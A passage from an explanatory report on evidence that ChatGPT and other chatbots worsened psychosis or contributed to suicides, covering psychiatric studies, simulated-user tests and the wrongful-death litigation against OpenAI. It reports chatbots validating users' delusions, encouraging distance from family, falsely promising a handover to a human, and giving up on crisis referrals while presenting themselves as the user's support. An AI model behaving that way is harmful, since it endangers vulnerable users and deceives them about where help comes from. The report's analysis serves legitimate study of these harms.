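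### What psychiatric records show

Doctors' notes avoid some of these problems because doctors are neither suing OpenAI nor defending it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. The notes were written between September 2022 and June 2025.

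The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read every matching note and judged 38 patients' notes compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem, recorded in eleven patients, and six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in ways that might help them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

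Comparing the 38 cases with the 32 doesn't show whether chatbots did more harm than good. Nobody had asked the patients systematically about chatbots, and a psychiatrist is more likely to record that a chatbot told a patient he was a prophet than that it kept him company on a bad evening. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had recorded. He also thinks that part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

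The researchers say they have not shown a direct causal link. Østergaard nevertheless argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible advice for patients, since a relapse can harm them far more than caution would. But it is a judgment about how to act under uncertainty, and the 38 cases do not measure the size of the risk.

A larger American study followed in October 2026. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and sorted those whose notes mentioned AI into three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use had apparently made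 the psychosis worse. Seventeen had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

The 28 worsened cases are 0.013 per cent of the patients. The Danish rate was about 0.07 per cent for harm of every kind but 0.02 per cent for delusions alone, so the rates in the two hospital systems were fairly similar. Bergson and colleagues overstate the match when they write that their figure also "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania. OpenAI estimated the share of all users, or of all messages, that show possible signs of these conditions in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT played a part. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded a harmful interaction at some time in more than three years.

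Of the 28 patients whose psychosis got worse, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. A chatbot that agrees with everything may be most dangerous when a delusion is still forming and the person could be talked out of it. The difference could also arise because doctors probably ask newly psychotic patients more questions about what has changed lately, and so hear more about chatbots.

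Bergson and colleagues also classified how the chatbot had affected each patient's illness. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and appeared to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. This pattern looks more like Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been in trouble for years before ChatGPT existed, than like a healthy person made ill by a chatbot. The findings fit the claim that ChatGPT contributed to some people's illness much better than the claim that it was the sole cause.

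The study is suggestive at best about GPT-4o's role. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released the model in May 2024, though the months after the release make up only about 57 per cent of the study period. But by then many more people were using chatbots and doctors had begun to hear about the problem, and either change could have raised the count. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the cases. The study is about psychosis, so it bears only indirectly on deaths like Soelberg's and Joe Ceccanti's.

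*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that evidence of this kind can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. This conclusion fits both studies.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can also pose as someone in trouble and send every chatbot the same messages, which gives them control they don't have when they study records. Nobody is actually at risk in these tests, so they measure the chatbots' replies but not how those replies affect people.

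*The Psychogenic Machine*, a 2025 benchmark, took simulated users through conversations in which a delusion gradually hardened. One simulated user had fallen in love with the chatbot and spoke of joining it in its world. The model replied that this "sounds like you might be thinking about hurting yourself", repeated that it was a program that existed nowhere the user could go, and gave contact details for help. When Soelberg wrote something similar to ChatGPT about another life and another place, its reply went along with the idea. The benchmark reply shows that the technology could produce a better response at about that time.

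But the models did much worse when the danger was implicit. They all performed poorly in another scenario, in which the user asked about starting a commune or retreat but was really setting up a cult. Conversations like Ceccanti's, which were about physics and time, are closer to the implicit kind.

The length of a conversation also matters. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that single-message tests cannot detect a slow deterioration, which is consistent with OpenAI's admission about long conversations. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in extended conversations, while a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge a delusion.

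### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o

OpenAI's tests suggest the same. The October 2025 post reports that psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies from an updated GPT-5 and older models in difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, and 39 per cent fewer on psychosis and other serious mental health problems. The experts agreed on 71 to 77 per cent of the replies, so what counts as a good answer is open to some debate.

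An automated test showed larger differences. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91 per cent of hard conversations about suicide and 92 per cent of those about psychosis and similar problems, up from 77 and 27 per cent for the August version. The 27 per cent calls for caution because OpenAI built its new mental health test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Such a test will give those models low scores, and the next model will look better by comparison even if it has only learned to handle those cases.

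Because OpenAI picked the test conversations for their difficulty, the scores also do not measure failure rates in everyday use. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI "admits" its tools fail to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. That figure seems to come from subtracting the 91 per cent score on those conversations from 100.

Most of OpenAI's numbers have not been independently checked, but they have some outside support. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT lab, which had earlier studied heavy users with the company, found that the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

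OpenAI tested short summaries that restate important safety context for a later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. It reported that safe replies improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases involving danger to other people. Such a summary might have made ChatGPT more careful with Lacey. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistake could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question as a crisis or miss a real crisis.

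### What happens when the user refuses help

The newest of these tests complicates the picture of steady improvement. Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026 (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). Each conversation began with one of fifteen statements written by clinicians, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a doctor or a friend, the simulated user declined. After up to ten refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

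All 17 chatbots recommended help, and in 99.7 per cent of conversations they did so in their first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending it after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

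Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version was less persistent. Persistence fell most in the two OpenAI lines, by about half. They do not know why. Developers may have gone too far in trying to make chatbots less mechanical with people who find a repeated hotline number cold.

Persistence is an imperfect measure of safety. Adam Raine received at least dozens of referrals and still died. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. The Claude models asked this in nearly every reply to a refusal, although they had mostly stopped suggesting outside help. Almost none of the chatbots asked why the user didn't want help. Only 2 per cent of the replies that urged help included that question, and the psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the same gap in Rottenberg's log.

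The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The families in the lawsuits complain of this combination, which evidently persisted after OpenAI retired GPT-4o and also occurred in other companies' chatbots. The test has clear limits, though. Nepal and colleagues reached the models through the interface for software developers, without the consumer apps' extra instructions and safety layers, and their user had no age, history or saved memories. They also didn't ask for dangerous information, so a chatbot that gave up early in this test may still have refused to help anyone die.

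Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) point out in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that no clinical test of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict what happens to real users at high risk. A model that scores better on these tests is probably safer, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to fewer deaths.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots plausibly prevent some suicides, because many people would otherwise have no one to talk to in the middle of the night. Varadarajan and colleagues note that nearly half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024.

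Randomized trials have found that some chatbots reduce symptoms. One is Therabot, which experts trained specifically for mental health treatment. But the participants mostly had mild or moderate problems, and such trials tend to exclude people in acute danger. A good result for Therabot is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design as a treatment, and even weaker evidence about someone in Zane Shamblin's condition. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials so far.

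Varadarajan and colleagues studied ordinary use. They began with Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already in treatment. The most common reason they gave for using a chatbot was not wanting to burden other people, and lack of access to care mattered less than one might expect.

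People across the survey reported benefits, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on the chatbot and more replies that made harm easier. This is consistent with chatbots being useful to most distressed people and riskier for the most vulnerable, though suicidal people also have more occasions to receive a bad reply. The survey leaves out anyone who has died, and because it has no comparison group of people who don't use AI, it cannot show whether participants were better or worse off for using it.

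The participants wanted honesty from a chatbot more than warmth, roughly the opposite of what a sycophantic model offers. Those with more serious conditions were less keen on the chatbot alerting others in a crisis, so alerts to relatives or counsellors may be least welcome to the people they are meant for.

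## How the courts have handled the claims

A civil court has to decide whether ChatGPT more likely than not contributed to one person's death, and whether OpenAI is legally to blame. It can do that without knowing whether ChatGPT raises or lowers suicide rates. By early December 2026, no court had ruled either way on whether ChatGPT caused any death, including the nine.

The suits over the nine deaths appear to have produced no trial date, settlement or ruling on whether the families' claims are legally sound. The known rulings mostly decide which judge hears which case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

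### What the families have to prove

The main claim in all the suits is that OpenAI designed GPT-4o defectively, and California law offers two ways to prove it. A family can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Lawyers for Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate seem to have written their complaint with this test in mind. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) quotes the complaint's argument that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions". Alternatively, a family can show that the design caused the harm, and OpenAI then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

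Under the second test, OpenAI could argue that the warmth the families complain of comforted millions of other people. The families would answer that a safer design was available, and point to the safeguards OpenAI added in the autumn of 2025. California courts generally don't allow later improvements as evidence of negligence, but they do allow them in strict liability claims, which is one reason the families make both kinds of claim.

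The claim of failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew, or could have known, at the time. The Raines' case depends largely on when the company learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. They must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Adam Raine might have ignored one, but his parents could argue that they would have watched his use of ChatGPT more closely.

To prove negligence, a family must show that OpenAI owed the user a duty of care and failed to meet it. OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, a 1988 case in which California's highest court held that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to professionals. The court was reluctant to impose a therapist's duties on everyone who listens to people in distress. But the church had not put a product on the market, and the families are suing over the product itself as well as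 what it failed to do. Soelberg's estate also accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence.

All the suits also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which allows a judge to order a company to change its practices. The families could use it to get the safeguards they want, such as automatically ending conversations about suicide.

### Aiding suicide under the Penal Code

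Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. The families of Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti allege that OpenAI broke this law. They do not need a criminal conviction, because under a doctrine called negligence per se, a family can use the breach of a safety law as evidence that a company was careless. Shamblin's parents also allege a breach of the state's manslaughter law, according to the petition filed with the Superior Court of California. The Raines make neither claim in their suit.

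The hardest part of section 401 to prove is that OpenAI acted "deliberately". No one suggests that an OpenAI employee read Shamblin's messages and decided to encourage him, and a court is unlikely to find that a program had criminal intent. His parents therefore base their claim on ChatGPT's design. According to McGuireWoods (2025), their complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately aided his suicide by building ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist, to stay engaged with suicidal users and to announce a handover to a human that never happened. But a company can design a chatbot to keep people talking without wanting any of them to die, so the families will need evidence linking the design to an intent to aid suicide.

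The claim is also stronger for some of the four deaths than for others. ChatGPT's published messages to Shamblin come closest to encouragement, and its messages to Lacey and Enneking come closest to aid or advice. Ceccanti's widow has the hardest case to make, because her lawyers have published no message in which he and ChatGPT discussed suicide.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that a company can make such choices badly in software as well as in physical goods.

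California judges have little direct precedent on the question. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, cites a 1984 California case about software supplied on punch cards. The court decided that the "true object of the transaction" was a service. But the case was about tax, and the reasons for taxing goods and services differently have little to do with who should pay when something injures a person.

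The closest precedent favours the families. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her claim that the chatbot was defectively designed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the company's blanket argument about software and looked at how the chatbot worked. She concluded that product liability law could cover defects in the app but not the ideas a chatbot expresses.

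The distinction between a defect in an app and an idea it expresses could cause problems for the families suing OpenAI. A missing alert or a false promise of human help is easy to describe as a defect. ChatGPT's advice to Shamblin about his parents' texts, "You don't owe them immediacy", looks more like an idea, although his family can argue that a defect (sycophancy) produced it. The Florida ruling does not bind a California judge, and it only allowed Garcia's claim to go ahead.

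If OpenAI won on this point, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove that the company was negligent. That would be harder, because they would have to show what a careful company would have done in 2024 and 2025.

### The test of cause

California juries usually decide cause by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

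The test is therefore easier to meet than headlines about ChatGPT "causing" deaths imply, but a jury must still judge what would have happened otherwise. It could conclude that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam Raine's death even if it accepted that he had been suicidal for years and had found information elsewhere. It could not conclude this if it thought he would have died in the same way had ChatGPT told him to let his family find the evidence of his plans.

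Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as a person's own free act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's fault and the death. In the leading California decision, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the appeal court held that when a defendant was merely negligent, a suicide breaks that link if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped, but not if the negligence left them unable to control the impulse. If the defendant meant to inflict serious mental distress, the family needs to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

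Under this rule, the cases that look strongest to a reader are not always the strongest in law. Shamblin's last conversation is deeply disturbing, but he wrote coherently for more than four hours, which OpenAI could use to argue that he was in control of his decision. Ceccanti and Soelberg were delusional, so it is easier to argue that they had lost control, if their families can show that ChatGPT contributed to their delusions. The rule may also explain why the lawyers attribute even Lacey's and Raine's deaths to delusional disorder in their petition, since a delusion would help rebut the argument that they acted freely.

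The families can also reply that American courts often refuse to let a defendant rely on a later event if that event is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient cannot easily escape blame by saying that the patient chose to die. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognize suicidal users and refer them to crisis lines, so it foresaw that some users would be suicidal. But OpenAI will say that it never took charge of its users the way a hospital takes charge of a patient.

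*Tate* is also older than strict product liability, which California's highest court adopted in 1963, so judges will have to decide how far its rule applies to a defective product. They may have to decide which state's law applies as well. Raine lived in California, but Lacey died in Georgia, Shamblin in Texas, Enneking in Florida, Ceccanti in Oregon and Suzanne Adams in Connecticut, and states differ on when a suicide breaks the chain of causation.

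For Adams the intervening act was her son's crime, so the question of foresight is about violence against someone else.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's fullest defence so far is its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, which relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and on the crisis referrals. Evidence of prior illness can defeat a claim if it shows that the death would have happened anyway. But the law generally does not excuse a company merely because a healthier person would have survived.

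The company also claims that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", according to PC Gamer. The words "in whole or in part" allow for two outcomes. In California, misuse defeats a product claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Less extraordinary misuse reduces the damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault. The Model Spec's instructions about suicidal users make it hard to argue that Adam's misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI has a better chance of persuading a jury to divide the blame, although many jurors would be reluctant to assign much of it to a 16-year-old.

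Free speech will probably be a larger issue for the judges than for the jury. The families' lawyers predicted in their petition that OpenAI would first file a demurrer, a motion arguing that a suit fails in law even if all its allegations are true, and that the motion would include First Amendment arguments. California courts have sided with publishers before. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued over the suicide of their son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne records. The appeal court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the death was not reasonably foreseeable.

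Osbourne, however, was singing to the public and knew nothing of the young man, whereas ChatGPT was replying to one person, who in several of these cases had just described a plan to die. The First Amendment gives little protection to someone who talks a particular person through a crime. It's also unsettled whether text generated by a model is anyone's speech. The judge in Garcia's case declined to treat the Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech, but she ruled at an early stage and left room for the company to raise the argument again.

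The other usual defence for internet companies is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why people rarely succeed in suing a social network over a stranger's post. OpenAI reportedly invoked it in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The law fits ChatGPT poorly because ChatGPT composed the sentences that the families object to, though OpenAI could argue that they were built from the user's words and from text that other people wrote. No ruling on this point in a ChatGPT death case appears to be public.

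OpenAI has made related arguments in lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow of one of the men killed has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A decision in Florida could come before any in California, but it would be of little help in the suicide cases, because a gunman who asks for information and kills strangers raises different questions of duty and foresight.

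### Twelve cases before one judge

California allows one judge to manage similar suits filed in different counties. The lawyers who filed the November suits asked for this on 14 November 2025, and Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request in San Francisco on 30 January 2026, ten days after DogeDesigner's post.

Murphy joined 12 cases together, according to the written order that the Superior Court of California filed on 3 February. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) also gave the number as 12, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave it as 13. The petition covered eight suits, and the court had received notice of four more before the hearing. A thirteenth, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, appeared only in a spreadsheet that the lawyers had emailed to the court. Murphy found no sign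 that they had given proper notice of it and left it for the next judge to consider. The Daily Journal published its report the day before the order was filed, so it probably counted the cases in the spreadsheet.

MLex correctly reported that there were 12 suits but mistakenly described them all as wrongful death suits, since Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks are alive. The order covers six of the nine deaths and the death of Austin Gordon, which is not among the nine.

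| Death | Lawsuit | Where the suit is | Section 401 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | *Raine v. OpenAI* | Coordinated proceeding | No |
| Amaurie Lacey | *Lacey v. OpenAI* | Coordinated proceeding | Yes |
| Zane Shamblin | *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | Coordinated proceeding | Yes |
| Joshua Enneking | *Enneking v. OpenAI* | Coordinated proceeding | Yes |
| Joe Ceccanti | *Fox v. OpenAI* | Coordinated proceeding | Yes |
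| Suzanne Adams | *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Coordinated proceeding | No |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Federal court, San Francisco | No |
| Alex Taylor | None | None | None |
| Sophie Rottenberg (inferred) | None | None | None |

OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines and Adams's estate, who share a lawyer, opposed it. The Raines had the most to lose from a delay, because theirs was the oldest case and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Murphy put every case on hold until a new judge took over. During the hold, nobody could ask the court to force the release of evidence or throw out a claim, which helps explain why there were so few rulings in 2026.

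Under coordination, one judge runs the preparation for trial so that an OpenAI engineer need not repeat the same testimony in each case, but each family keeps its own claim and must separately prove what caused the death. The lawyers estimated that the original eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and the exchange of terabytes of data. They also expected each side to challenge the other's experts. California judges can exclude speculative expert opinion, so psychiatrists who testify that a chatbot worsened someone's illness will have to explain how they know, when researchers in the field say they have not proved causation.

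The case then went to Judge Ethan Schulman. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four lead lawyers, one lawyer to deal with the court, and a steering committee of six, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. The warning may reflect the earlier split over coordination, though judges often give such warnings to large groups of lawyers.

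More suits have joined since. OpenAI said in February that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect new cases, and by December there were 33, according to Focal News. Judges who manage this many suits often try a few first so that both sides can see how juries react. The choice would matter here because a jury that read Shamblin's last conversation would be judging the same model on very different evidence from a jury that read Ceccanti's talk of physics and time.

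### The federal ruling on the Soelberg suit

Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, outside the coordinated proceeding. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because Adams's estate was already suing in state court over the same events, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court case, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances.

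Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April to defer to the state court. He accepted that the two suits share facts, defendants and kinds of claim, but found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. He wrote, in a passage Courthouse News quotes, that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. OpenAI might also have known of one risk and not the other, which matters for the claim that it failed to warn. Seeborg added that the company had repeatedly misstated the law by suggesting that he had to defer.

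Seeborg ruled only on whether his court should wait, not on whether the allegations were true or amounted to a valid claim. But his reasoning is relevant to causation, because he treated the two deaths as separate questions even though they happened in the same house and followed the same conversations. One court could correctly find OpenAI responsible for the suicide while the other correctly finds it not responsible for the killing.

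### The Character.AI settlement

Garcia's case ended without a trial, so it did not show how a jury would view chatbots and suicide. In January 2026, about two weeks before Musk's warning, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. Dawn quotes a court filing that describes a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", with undisclosed terms. Google was involved because it had a licensing deal with Character.AI and because, according to Fortune (2026), the families' lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google.

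The settlement concerned another company's chatbots and contained no finding about cause. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the prospect of grieving parents testifying in public, so the settlement is poor evidence that the claims were true. The ChatGPT suits could also end in a settlement. The lawyers who sought coordination told the court that mass litigation rarely settles unless a court has first brought the individual cases together. If OpenAI settled on similar terms, the families would receive money and perhaps changes to ChatGPT, but the full chat logs could stay sealed and no jury would decide whether the conversations were a substantial factor in any of the deaths.
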